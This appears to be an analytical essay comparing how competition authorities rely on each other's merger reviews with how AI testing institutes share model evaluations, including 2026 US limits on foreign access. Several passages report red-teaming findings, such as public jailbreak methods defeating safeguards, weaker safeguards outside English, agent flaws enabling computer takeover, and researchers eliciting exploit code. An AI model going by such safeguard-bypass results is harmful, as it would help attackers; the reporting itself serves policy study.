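An authority can sometimes protect its own market without a veto when another authority has already solved the problem. In 2010, Australia allowed two makers of laboratory instruments to merge on condition that they kept the promises they had made to the European Commission. This is an example of reliance, in which an authority uses another's review or conditions in place of some or all of its own.

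Reliance differs from comity, which means taking another state's important interests into account when applying one's own law. Under negative comity, an authority holds back to avoid harming those interests. Under positive comity, an authority asks a foreign counterpart to act against a problem in the counterpart's territory, and the counterpart considers the request.

Suppose two companies with all their factories in Germany want to merge, and Canada expects the merger to raise prices for Canadian customers. Under negative comity, Canada would not demand the sale of a German factory if a supply contract for Canadian customers would work as well. Under positive comity, Canada would ask the German authority to deal with the problem. Canada would be relying on Germany if the German authority had already ordered the sale of a factory and Canada closed its own case because that sale would also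 protect Canadians.

The 1991 agreement between the United States and the European Communities provides for both positive and negative comity. A 1998 agreement set out positive comity in more detail but excluded mergers. A merger authority usually has its own legal duty to review a deal by a deadline, which makes it hard to hand the case to another authority. Israel's treatment of the Çimsa cement merger had the effect of negative comity, since it protected Israeli buyers without stopping the sale of a Spanish factory.

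### Degrees of reliance

In 2010 the American network equipment company Cisco bought Tandberg, a maker of videoconferencing systems. Both sold telepresence, a high-definition form of videoconferencing. Cisco promised the European Commission that it would help competitors' systems work with its own and give up ownership of the protocol its systems used. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Will Not Challenge Cisco's Acquisition of Tandberg* gives these promises and the rapid change in the market as reasons for allowing the deal.

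The DOJ still carried out its own extensive investigation, interviewing many customers and others in the industry. It relied on the Commission only for part of the solution. Waivers from the merging companies and others in the industry helped the two authorities compare their views.

Canada relied more heavily on other authorities in 2012, when United Technologies bought the aerospace company Goodrich. The Canadian authority cleared the deal because the conditions the companies had agreed with the American and EU authorities seemed sufficient to protect competition in Canada. Similarly, Chile and Australia cleared or decided not to challenge the merger of Dow and DuPont because the worldwide conditions the Commission had accepted would address all their concerns. García Pabón and Hogg describe such reliance as relatively common.

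Australia went further in the laboratory instruments case, Agilent's purchase of Varian, by making the foreign conditions enforceable in Australia. According to the European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.5611* (2010), Agilent notified the Commission in November 2009 and got clearance in January on the condition that it sell one of its own businesses and three of Varian's. Ten weeks later, Australia's authority, the ACCC (2010), accepted a legal undertaking from Agilent to comply with its commitments to the Commission. The ACCC also approved the two buyers, Inficon and Bruker.

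The Australian authority had worried that fewer companies would sell these instruments in Australia. The buyers of the divested businesses could supply Australia through their existing channels, so the divestitures agreed in Europe resolved this concern too. If Agilent broke its promises, Australia could go to its own courts instead of waiting for the Commission to act.

The US Federal Trade Commission issued its own order on the same merger, *In the Matter of Agilent Technologies, Inc* (2010), rather than leaving the matter to Europe. A separate order means more paperwork, but it lets an authority set its own terms and enforce them directly. García Pabón and Hogg recommend that even authorities that adopt foreign conditions keep some room to adjust them to local concerns.

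### Britain's policy of waiting

Britain has turned reliance into a written policy for some mergers. The idea is not entirely new. In the CMA's *International cooperation in merger investigations* (2021), officials told companies that the authority might not open a case immediately if conditions imposed abroad were likely to solve any British problem. The CMA's guidance of October 2025 sets out how this "wait and see" approach works for a merger that the companies have not notified:

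1. Officials decide that the merger has a reasonable chance of needing an in-depth investigation, but that all the markets of concern are wider than Britain.
2. They tell the companies that the CMA will wait, and ask for regular updates and for waivers so that they can talk to the other authorities.
3. If the other authorities clear the merger unconditionally, the CMA generally does nothing. If they impose conditions, it considers whether these remove the British concerns completely and whether anyone will monitor and enforce them in Britain.
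4. If the conditions fall short, the CMA can open its own investigation, up to four months after the merger is complete and public.

The CMA gives IAG's purchase of Air Europa as an example of waiting that did not work. It held off because it understood that any conditions agreed with the European Commission would cover Britain. When it became clear that the conditions would not deal with British concerns, the CMA called the merger in for review.

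Companies generally welcomed the policy in a consultation, but many worried about being investigated late. Some wanted a cut-off date, which the CMA refused because a foreign authority might change its conditions at any time. One respondent objected that the whole approach was in tension with the CMA's legal duties. The respondent proposed that the CMA decide whether to wait by asking if a British company was involved, but the CMA replied that this would burden British companies and could discourage investment.

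So far the CMA has rarely used the policy formally. Global Legal Post's *United Kingdom* (2026), a legal guide, reports only two such cases in 2025–26. Another authority had cleared one of the mergers, and the second case was still pending in late April. The CMA may leave deals to other authorities more often than this suggests, because companies can also explain in a short briefing paper why it need not investigate.

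The CMA can also divide the work with other authorities. When the offshore engineering companies Subsea 7 and Saipem merged, it examined only the effects in the British North Sea and left concerns about deep-sea markets elsewhere to them.

Two other cases show why companies can't count on the CMA to wait. The American authorities cleared Getty Images' merger with its rival Shutterstock without a Second Request. But the CMA was worried about the supply of news and other editorial pictures in Britain, so it required the companies to sell Shutterstock's worldwide editorial business, and Getty dropped the merger. In the merger of the bakery companies Vandemoortele and Délifrance, the CMA was close to accepting a sale that mirrored the EU's conditions. But the companies had not found a buyer by the British deadline, and the CMA opened a second-phase investigation.

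Weil's *The CMA’s 4Ps mergers reform*, a law firm's commentary, doubts that the policy is reliable enough for companies, because the CMA might still intervene late. The criticism seems fair, but the CMA could hardly remove that risk without promising to accept conditions it had not yet seen.

### Designing conditions together

Authorities can avoid some of these problems by designing the conditions jointly. The companies often propose a worldwide package, and each authority then asks for changes to suit its own market. The US-EU Merger Working Group recommends that, as far as confidentiality allows, American and EU officials exchange and comment on draft conditions and hold joint meetings with the companies, the buyers and the trustees who will monitor the sale.

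In the Linde and Praxair merger, selling the Americas package to a single buyer mattered because separate buyers in Brazil, Chile and Colombia might each have been too small to compete with a merged company operating in all three. The shared monitoring trustee gave the authorities a common set of facts about the sales, and the companies did not have to answer the same questions from several trustees.

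The common package still allowed local differences. Chile's additional carbon dioxide contract gave the buyer terms equivalent to those that Praxair's Chilean business received. Argentina took into account the earlier sales elsewhere in the region before imposing its own conditions. Korea told the OECD and the International Competition Network that its close work with the FTC on this merger had helped make the conditions credible.

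Zimmer's purchase of Biomet shows the limits of this approach, because no single buyer suited every authority. A company that would be a useful new competitor in Japan may already be one of the largest suppliers in the United States, where buying more of the market would create a new problem. Separate sales solved this but did not produce a single worldwide competitor of the kind the authorities wanted in the Americas. They may also need separate trustees, who then have to share information.

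Authorities do not routinely design conditions together. In the 2021 survey by the OECD and the International Competition Network, 40% of responding authorities had never coordinated conditions when cooperating on mergers. Some may never have had a suitable case, or may have lacked the necessary waivers.

### Joint tests by the British and American institutes

AI testing bodies have less experience than competition authorities in relying on each other's reviews, but they have tested models together. In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed to work jointly on testing. Their AI institutes then tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared their findings.

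Two institutes tested Claude's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get around its safeguards. Both found that publicly known methods usually defeated the built-in safeguards they tested, so either could have relied on the other's finding without being misled.

The hacking results for o1 were less consistent:

- The American institute used 40 public challenges. o1 solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best of the other models.
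- The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them private. o1 solved 36% of those at what the institute called apprentice level, compared with 46% for the best of the other models.

o1 therefore appeared better at hacking than earlier models in one set of tests, and worse than at least one of them in the other. The results could both have been right, because the challenges differed. But a third country that relied on only one set of tests could have been misled about whether o1 was an advance.

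In 2025 both institutes changed their names and put more emphasis on security. They continued to work with OpenAI and Anthropic, often looking for weaknesses that the developers could fix. OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one working day. The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

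In September 2026, joint testing was briefly replaced by sequential testing. The White House wanted the British institute's access to remain interrupted until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. If this order became permanent, Britain would depend more on American findings, but could rely on them only if the Americans agreed to share them.

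### The international network's exercises

Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Singapore, launched an international network of AI institutes in November 2024. They have used joint exercises mainly to find out whether different institutes get comparable results when they run the same test.

The network's first exercise examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. Experts from Britain, the United States and Singapore tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising or answering questions about a text. They found that small differences in method could noticeably change the scores.

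In the next exercise, institutes tested whether two other open-weight models refused harmful requests in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Korean. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The institutes also used an AI model to grade the answers, and found that people still needed to check its judgements.

An exercise in July 2025 moved on to agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. One group looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another at hacking. The organisers were more interested in how to test agents than in ranking the models, because settings such as the number of attempts can affect the results.

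These exercises are useful preparation for reliance, but they leave out some of its hardest problems. The first two used models that anyone could download, so no institute had to persuade a developer to give access to a secret product, and no launch date was approaching.

### What an examiner needs before relying on another

The merger cases suggest that one authority should rely on another's review only if both are concerned with a similar harm, the review's method is sound, the relying authority can see the evidence, and the conditions are enforceable. Applying these requirements to AI models is an inference, but most of the questions are much the same.

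Australia could rely on Europe in the Agilent case because the same sale would remedy the loss of suppliers in both places, but Israel could not rely on Spain's conditions in the cement merger. In one respect, AI models are better suited than mergers to this kind of reliance. The same weights have the same abilities in London and Tokyo, so a finding that a model can write working attack software applies in both.

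The same model may cause different harm in different countries, and safeguards that work in English may fail in Swahili. An examiner could therefore rely on a foreign institute's test of what a model can do, but judge the consequences at home for itself. It would also need to know that the institute had tested the same version with the same safeguards.

The original review's method matters because an authority that relies on the review inherits its gaps. Only some authorities considered innovation in the Dow and DuPont merger, so an authority relying on a review that left it out would have missed the concern. For AI models, a warning is also easier to confirm than a reassurance. If one institute shows that a model can break into a system, another can confirm this by repeating the attack. But a model may fail to break in only because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time.

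The relying institute can check part of the work with little effort by rerunning a random sample of tasks. If a foreign institute records results for 200 tasks and 20 of those results are wrong, a random sample of 20 tasks has about an 89% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones. This would catch careless testing or recording, but would not reveal that the 200 tasks had left out an important danger.

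The institute needs to see the evidence to make such a check. The British merger team in the Ecolab case could not rely on American evidence it had not seen, and a foreign examiner given only a one-page summary of a model test would be in the same position. The examiner would need the tasks, the model's settings and the full record of what the model did.

An authority can more easily check another's findings when a model's weights are public. The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Any institute with enough computing power can download the two models and repeat the tests on them without asking their developers.

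For AI models, enforcement is the weakest point of relying on another authority's conditions. In 2015 a group led by the investment company Brookfield tried to buy Asciano, an Australian rail and ports business. Brookfield already owned a rail network and leased a coal terminal that Asciano's competitors used, and it offered conditions that relied partly on rules enforced by state regulators. Australia's competition authority rejected the conditions because the state rules could change and critics already considered some of them ineffective, according to its account in the OECD's *Agency decision-making in merger cases* (2016).

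A British institute that relied on a developer's promises to the European Commission would face a similar risk. The Commission can make such promises binding under the AI Act, but they might cover only the version sold in the EU, and the Commission could later release the developer from them. The developer could make a parallel written promise to Britain, as Agilent did to Australia. But unless the institute had new powers or an enforceable contract, it could do little if the developer broke that promise.

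In the meantime, the institute may find positive comity more useful. It could ask the Commission to act on a danger that the AI Act covers, and Britain would benefit if the developer then fixed the model everywhere.

An institute could also copy the CMA and wait for another examiner's result before deciding whether to run its own tests. Intervening late would be less disruptive for a hosted model than for a merger, because the developer can change the model without separating two businesses. If the developer plans to publish the weights, however, the institute would have to decide before publication.

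### Common safeguards and who could monitor them

The easiest safeguards to share as common conditions would be those that a developer applies once, with the same effect everywhere. Similarly, in merger review, the sale of a worldwide business can solve a competition problem in several countries.

| Safeguard | Suitable as a common condition? | What a monitor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Yes, because it affects every copy of the model | Training records and tests of the finished model |
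| Protecting the weights from theft | Yes, if the same protection applies wherever the developer stores them | Security at each site |
| Blocking dangerous requests | Yes for hosted models, if the developer uses the same filters everywhere | Repeated attempts to get past the filters, in several languages |
| Limiting risky abilities to approved users | Partly, because countries may want to approve different users | Access records |
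| Watching for misuse and closing accounts | Partly, because privacy laws differ | A sample of cases and how quickly staff responded |

Examiners would also have to write the conditions precisely. In 2015 the Australian authority opposed a merger of Sea Swift and Toll Marine, two shipping companies that served remote communities. Sea Swift had promised to limit its prices and maintain its services, but the authority thought the broad wording and exemptions might let it avoid some obligations while technically complying. According to the OECD paper, the promises also included no independent audit. A tribunal later took a more favourable view and allowed the merger with conditions, so such promises can be acceptable.

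A developer's promise to "maintain appropriate safeguards" on a model would be similarly hard to enforce. A better condition might give a specified team of testers 200 hours to look for a method that reliably gets the model to provide certain dangerous instructions. If they found one, the developer would have to fix the weakness within a set time. Examiners would need to update the test as attackers improved.

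A common monitor could do these checks and send the same report to every examiner. Competition authorities have used outside monitors for technical promises as well as for sales. Cisco (2010) announced that the Commission had approved the firm CompetitionRx to oversee Cisco's promises on interoperability with competitors' videoconferencing systems. A monitor overseeing an AI developer would similarly have to understand the product well enough to notice if the developer formally complied but made the safeguard useless in practice.

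A government institute could serve as the monitor, but other governments might not trust it with their companies' secrets. Examiners could share an independent evaluator more easily if they all approved its appointment and the developer could not dismiss it. The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord would need that independence before foreign examiners could reasonably rely on them. Where security rules prevented one monitor from seeing everything, each country could appoint its own, and the monitors could exchange findings.

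### Free-riding and shared blind spots

One objection is that reliance rewards countries that do no work. If Britain spends heavily on testing and publishes the results, another government can use them for free and may never build its own institute. García Pabón and Hogg cite an earlier OECD discussion, which concluded that relying on another authority, where appropriate, is not unproductive free-riding, because it saves officials and companies from repeating work. This is a good defence of reliance by a small competition authority, whose own review would probably have added little.

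The defence is weaker if every country waits for another to start. Suppose five institutes each need 100 staff-weeks to test a model thoroughly, or 500 in total. If one does the full review and the other four each spend 20 staff-weeks checking it, the total falls to 180, but the first institute does more than half the work. They could instead divide the review into five topics, with each institute spending 20 staff-weeks on its own topic and four checking each of the other topics. The total would still be 180, but each institute would contribute 36 and keep some practical experience of testing.

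If institutes divide the work by topic, one that tests only biological risks may lose the ability to judge a hacking test, and could have no substitute if a partner stopped sharing its work. Rotating topics with each new model would help, but it would give each institute less time to become expert.

Shared blind spots are a more serious objection. Suppose each of three examiners has a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%. If two rely on the third, that chance rises to 20%. Even three separate reviews may help little if the examiners think alike. If 15 of the 20 percentage points come from a gap in tests that all three use, the chance that they all miss the danger is still about 15%.

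The British institute's Inspect software makes this worse only if the institutes also share tests, or if a fault in the software affects the results. Institutes can use it to run very different tests. If they relied on one another for the core tests, they would have more time to look for dangers those tests miss. A Kenyan institute might try to get past the safeguards in Swahili, while a British one tested the model against the software its hospitals use.

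## National interest in the review

An institute that relies on a foreign review has to trust that the officials' only purpose was to assess the model. Competition authorities sometimes doubt each other's motives too, because national interests can influence a merger review in several ways.

Usually an authority just protects customers in its own territory, as Israel did when it required a new supplier of white cement. Competition laws provide for this, and foreign governments rarely object unless the remedy extends into their territory.

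Some merger laws add a public-interest test, which lets officials or ministers weigh factors other than competition. British ministers can intervene in a merger over national security, media plurality, financial stability or a public health emergency. South Africa's authorities must consider a merger's effect on jobs. Such decisions may favour domestic interests, but companies can read the grounds for intervening in advance.

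A government uses a review as leverage when approval depends on something unrelated to the merger, such as another country's tariffs. One way to identify leverage is to ask whether the authority would have decided differently about the same merger if the unrelated dispute had ended. Officials seldom admit that it would, so outsiders have to infer the answer from the timing and what governments say later.

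### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

In December 1996 Boeing agreed to buy McDonnell Douglas, its only American competitor in large passenger jets. The deal would leave Airbus, then a consortium of European companies, as the only other large maker. The FTC cleared it in July 1997 without conditions, by four votes to one. The majority thought McDonnell Douglas had fallen so far behind that it no longer influenced the price of new planes.

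The European Commission considered Boeing already dominant, with about 64% of the market. McDonnell Douglas sold few new planes, but airlines still flew many of its old ones. The merger would raise Boeing's share of the planes in service from 60% to 84%, which would strengthen its ties with airlines. The Commission also objected to contracts in which American Airlines, Delta and Continental had agreed to buy only from Boeing for 20 years.

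The dispute soon involved politicians. President Clinton said publicly that the United States had options of its own, and American officials discussed tariffs on European planes and limits on flights to France. In the last days before the Commission's decision, Boeing improved its offer:

- It would not enforce the three exclusive contracts, and would generally sign no new ones for ten years.
- It would keep McDonnell Douglas's passenger jet business as a separate company for ten years.
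- It would license patents from government-funded research to competitors.

The Commission cleared the merger on 30 July 1997. American critics accused the Commission of protecting Airbus. This is hard to prove or refute because anything that stopped Boeing from signing airlines to exclusive contracts helped Airbus sell planes, but also preserved the airlines' only alternative to Boeing. The FTC's statement gave the Commission some support by calling the contracts "potentially troubling". A better criticism is that Boeing had signed them separately from the merger, so the Commission was using the review to solve a problem the deal had not created.

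The American threats are easier to classify as leverage, since flights to France have no bearing on whether a merger harms airlines. It is uncertain how much the threats mattered, because both sides had reason to settle without them. The Commission had a legal deadline, and Boeing risked a large fine if it ignored a prohibition.

Washington also told the Commission, through a more regular channel, that a prohibition could harm American defence interests. In an example of comity, the Commission took this into account by limiting its demands to civil aircraft.

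### Copper for China

In 2012 the commodity trader Glencore and the mining company Xstrata, both based in Switzerland, agreed to merge. The European Commission was worried about the zinc market and cleared the deal after Glencore promised to end a supply agreement with a large European zinc producer and sell its stake in that company. South Africa's tribunal applied its public-interest test and limited how many employees the merged company could dismiss.

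China's authority took until April 2013 to approve the merger. Chinese law requires it to consider a merger's effect on "national economic development" as well as on competition. The two companies supplied only about 12% of the copper concentrate, or partly processed ore, sold in China. But China depended heavily on imports, and the authority set conditions that went well beyond the European ones. The companies had to sell Las Bambas, a large copper mine that Xstrata was building in Peru, to a buyer acceptable to the authority. They also had to offer Chinese customers at least 900,000 tonnes of copper concentrate a year until 2020.

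A consortium led by a subsidiary of China Minmetals, a state-owned company, agreed to buy the mine in 2014 for about $6 billion.

The supply condition protected Chinese customers, much as merger conditions elsewhere do. The sale of the mine is harder to explain on competition grounds, given the companies' modest share. It probably makes most sense as a public-interest decision, because Chinese law allowed the authority to consider the country's need for copper. However, the authority justified its published decision mainly on competition grounds, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gave to economic development. Such a broad test lets a government pursue industrial policy through merger review without breaking its own law.

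### Chip mergers during trade disputes

The American chip designer Qualcomm agreed in 2016 to buy NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, and later raised its offer to $44 billion. By early 2018 eight of the nine required authorities had approved the deal, leaving only China's. In April the United States banned American companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. The two countries imposed tariffs on each other in early July. Later that month the merger contract's deadline passed without a Chinese decision, and Qualcomm dropped the purchase and paid NXP a $2 billion fee.

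China's authority denied any link with trade and said that Qualcomm's proposals had not solved the competition problems. But in December 2018, after Presidents Trump and Xi met to negotiate a truce in the trade war, the White House announced that Xi was open to approving the deal if the companies presented it again. Qualcomm replied that the deal was over. Nothing about the merger had changed since July, so the announcement is strong evidence that China used the review as leverage in the trade dispute, although it comes from the American side of the talks.

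Synopsys, which makes chip design software, had more success with its $35 billion purchase of Ansys, which makes engineering simulation software. The companies announced the deal in January 2024. By the end of May 2025 the EU, Britain and the United States had cleared it on condition that the companies sell certain products. That week Washington restricted exports of chip design software to China. The Financial Times reported in June that China was delaying its approval. The United States lifted the restrictions in early July, China approved the merger less than two weeks later, and the companies completed it within days.

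The order of events suggests that the dispute affected the timing, but at least part of the delay could have had a legitimate reason. China's conditions required the companies to honour contracts with Chinese customers and keep their software compatible with competitors' products. Synopsys could not credibly promise to keep supplying those customers while the US government prohibited it from doing so. The American restriction was therefore relevant to the merger itself, and was also a grievance that China could use its review to settle. Tariffs had no similar connection to Qualcomm's purchase.

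### Whether EU merger control favours European companies

After the Boeing and GE cases, many American commentators suspected the Commission of protecting European companies. Two statistical studies have tested this, with different results.

In *Is European M&A Regulation Protectionist?*, Aktas, de Bodt and Roll (2007) studied 290 acquisitions that the Commission examined in the 1990s. They used the share prices of the merging companies' competitors to infer what investors expected. If a merger is likely to raise prices across the market, competitors benefit and their shares should rise. If it will create a more efficient company, customers benefit but competitors suffer, and their shares should fall. An authority that cares only about customers should therefore not intervene more often when competitors' shares fall. They found that when the buyer was foreign, the Commission was more likely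 to intervene if European competitors stood to lose more, which is what a protectionist authority would do.

Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick (2018), in *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?*, studied a much larger sample of more than 5,000 mergers notified between 1990 and 2014. They found no sign that the Commission challenged deals more often when the buyer was foreign rather than European. If anything, it challenged those deals less often.

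The second study is better evidence about the Commission's general practice because it covers far more deals and a longer period. But it measures something different from the first, since a regulator could treat foreign buyers no worse on average and still protect a European company when one was in danger. It also cannot rule out favouritism in a few famous cases, because if politics had decided five of the 5,000 mergers, that 0.1% of the sample would be too small to show up in an average.

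National governments have a worse record. Dinc and Erel (2013), in *Economic Nationalism in Mergers and Acquisitions*, collected government reactions to the largest merger attempts in 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2006. Governments often preferred that the target company stay in domestic hands, and their opposition stopped deals and discouraged later foreign bids. The Commission has sometimes resisted such pressure. In 2019 it prohibited the merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom, which the French and German governments had supported to create a European champion.

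Together, the studies suggest that it helps to give the decision to an authority at some distance from national ministers. Decisions about frontier models are made with less of this distance. The White House itself intervened in the American cases of 2026 for reasons of national security, where governments expect to have the last word.

### The June limits on foreign access

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for cyber defence. Three days later the American government barred all foreign nationals from access to either version, whether they were inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. By several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models (Stanciuc 2026, *US order to block foreign access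 to Anthropic’s top models*).

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same.

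The government disagreed. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response to the problem. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if its comparison with other models is right, banning these two models did little to keep the capability from foreigners.

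The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. A Commerce Department spokesman quoted by Fortune (2026) said officials had worked to "ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security", which combines commercial and security aims. On 30 June, after 18 days, the government lifted the controls entirely. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding foreign partners.

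By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised American officials wider early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The Commerce Department cited the company's commitments when it lifted the controls, and reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The result resembles a merger clearance with conditions, except that the model was already on sale and Anthropic had no published test to meet.

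OpenAI faced a milder restriction. In late June the White House asked it to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a domestic developer to restrict a model before launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report that by mid-July both companies needed approval for their lists of trusted partners. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

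### The September request

AISI, the British institute, had kept its early access until then. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Reuters that the institute had received almost every frontier model before deployment (Sandle).

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says, citing the Financial Times, that comparable American organisations did get access, and that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI. British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist to align with the Trump administration. A government spokesperson was more diplomatic in public, telling ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1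 from UK safety testing body*) that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Anthropic did not explain its decision at the time. A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Two days before the report, the companies had launched three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

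In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) writes that the White House prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. This is plausible because Anthropic's launch announcement mentioned coordinating with the government on access for foreign partners. But the launch came more than three weeks before anyone reported the White House's request, and a general rule against sharing would not explain why AISI received GPT-6 Astra at about the same time.

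On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Narayan. Developers could again give AISI unreleased models, and the change covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. Counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted 40 days.

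The US reversal restored developers' permission to share their models with AISI. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the reversal in terms of what developers can do without trouble from the administration. Developers can still refuse to share their models, because AISI has no power to compel them.

### Security, protectionism or leverage

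The American government said it wanted to secure American systems before the models went to partners. This is reasonable for a model that is very good at hacking. If the model can find flaws in the software that runs American hospitals, officials will want to fix them before more people can use it. Every extra group with access also adds some risk of a leak.

However, the aim explains a delay for foreign customers better than one for a testing institute, because AISI's early findings could help the Americans protect their systems sooner, especially as AISI has a much larger budget than its American counterpart.

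A senior official gave Politico another reason, which Stan also reports: the developers are American. That would be a reason to go first even with a harmless model. The official added that the government had treated every new frontier model this way, which seems inconsistent with AISI's work on Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra unless American agencies had finished testing both before the British began.

British officials had reason to fear protectionism, but the evidence for it is thin. The White House did not stop American companies from selling most of their models in Britain, and no British developer was competing with Mythos. The White House preferred American institutions to foreign ones. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in The Next Web, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On this view, foreign institutes' dependence on early access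 could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

There is even less evidence of leverage. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it censored less online speech, but none of the news reports describes such an American demand. In the Qualcomm case, Xi's reported offer linked approval to the trade talks. Nothing similar has emerged here, though a government that can interrupt access at will could use that power as leverage later. The request therefore most resembles public-interest decisions, with the important difference that the White House was not applying a published legal test.

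### Safeguards against political pressure

Merger control limits political pressure mainly through published reasons, courts and deadlines. Each has worked better in some cases than in others.

Published reasons let outsiders check a decision. Anyone can read why the Commission objected to Boeing's contracts and compare this with the FTC's concern about them. Reasons helped less in Glencore's case because the Chinese test was so broad. Qualcomm's deal expired while the authority was still considering it, so there was no decision to explain.

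Courts can correct an authority's decision, but usually too late to save the merger. GE's appeal took more than four years. The prospect of an appeal may still make officials more careful, because they know judges will read their evidence. However, a company can't appeal until there is a decision, so a country that wants to apply pressure can avoid an appeal by delaying.

Deadlines are meant to prevent this. They work fairly well in the EU, where a merger counts as cleared if the Commission misses its final date. China's 180-day limit did not protect Qualcomm, which withdrew its application in April 2018 and refiled, restarting the period. China's authority can now also pause the review period, which makes the limit even less useful.

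The two American interventions over models had almost none of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | EU merger control | June export control | September request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published legal test | Yes | Broad national security grounds | None |
| Published reasons | Yes | No details in the letter | An anonymous official's remarks |
| Court review | Yes | Very limited | No order to challenge |
| Deadline | Yes | None | None published |

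American law exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review, so a developer would probably have to challenge one on constitutional grounds. A developer could in theory ignore a request, but the June order had shown what the government could do to a company that displeased it. AISI was in a weaker position than either developer because the White House had addressed the request to the developers and Britain had no formal role.

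Anthropic argued in June that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law requiring such a process would protect developers but would not necessarily help foreign examiners. Congress could require an American regulator to meet deadlines and explain its decisions, and still let it bar developers from sharing a model abroad until its review was finished.

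Governments could deal with this separately. For example, the United States could keep a right to test first but limit it to ten days. Developers could then share the model with AISI unless American officials had sent Britain a written reason for a longer delay. The officials could keep classified details confidential, but they would still have to give a reason. Washington used a similar channel under the 1991 competition agreement to explain its defence interests to the European Commission in the Boeing case.

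Such an arrangement would make an interruption harder to impose quietly and would give AISI a date on which to expect the model, though it would not bind a president determined to ignore it. It would have to cover requests as well as formal orders, because the White House interrupted the British tests with only a request.

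## Lead authorities and international bodies

Even if Washington had to explain its delays to Britain, each government would still decide for itself. Since the early 1990s, lawyers and economists have proposed going further in merger control and giving one authority a special role in each cross-border case. The proposals centralise decisions to different degrees:

- A voluntary coordinator gathers evidence and recommends a common solution, but every authority still makes its own decision.
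- A lead authority decides the case for all the countries involved.
- A supranational agency, which belongs to no single country, takes over the review.

### A coordinator nobody has to follow

*Multijurisdictional Mergers*, published by an American advisory committee in 2000, recommended that authorities share work in stages, building on what they had already tried. When the oil services companies Halliburton and Dresser merged, the European Commission relied on an American settlement to deal with a worldwide problem in drilling fluids. When Federal-Mogul, an American maker of car parts, bought its British competitor T&N, the German authority was worried about dry bearings. The US Federal Trade Commission apparently was not, but it still included the sale of dry bearings businesses in its own settlement, which spared Federal-Mogul a separate procedure in Germany.

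The committee's more ambitious idea was a coordinating agency:

1. The companies notify every authority as usual.
2. One authority collects the information and assesses the merger's effects in all the markets concerned.
3. The other authorities send it their comments.
4. It recommends conditions that should satisfy all of them.

The committee left open whether the other authorities would have to accept the result or would only be expected to. *Towards Rationalizing Multiple Competition Policy Enforcement Procedures* (Budzinski, 2014), a paper for the OECD, describes a purely voluntary version that Neil Campbell and Michael Trebilcock proposed in 1993. In that version, the other authorities continue their own reviews and can ignore the recommendation or leave at any stage.

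A coordinator would save companies from answering the same questions many times and give small authorities analysis they lack the resources to produce. But as Budzinski points out, it would add little where authorities were reluctant to share their views or adjust their decisions. It would therefore help least in disputes like the one over GE and Honeywell.

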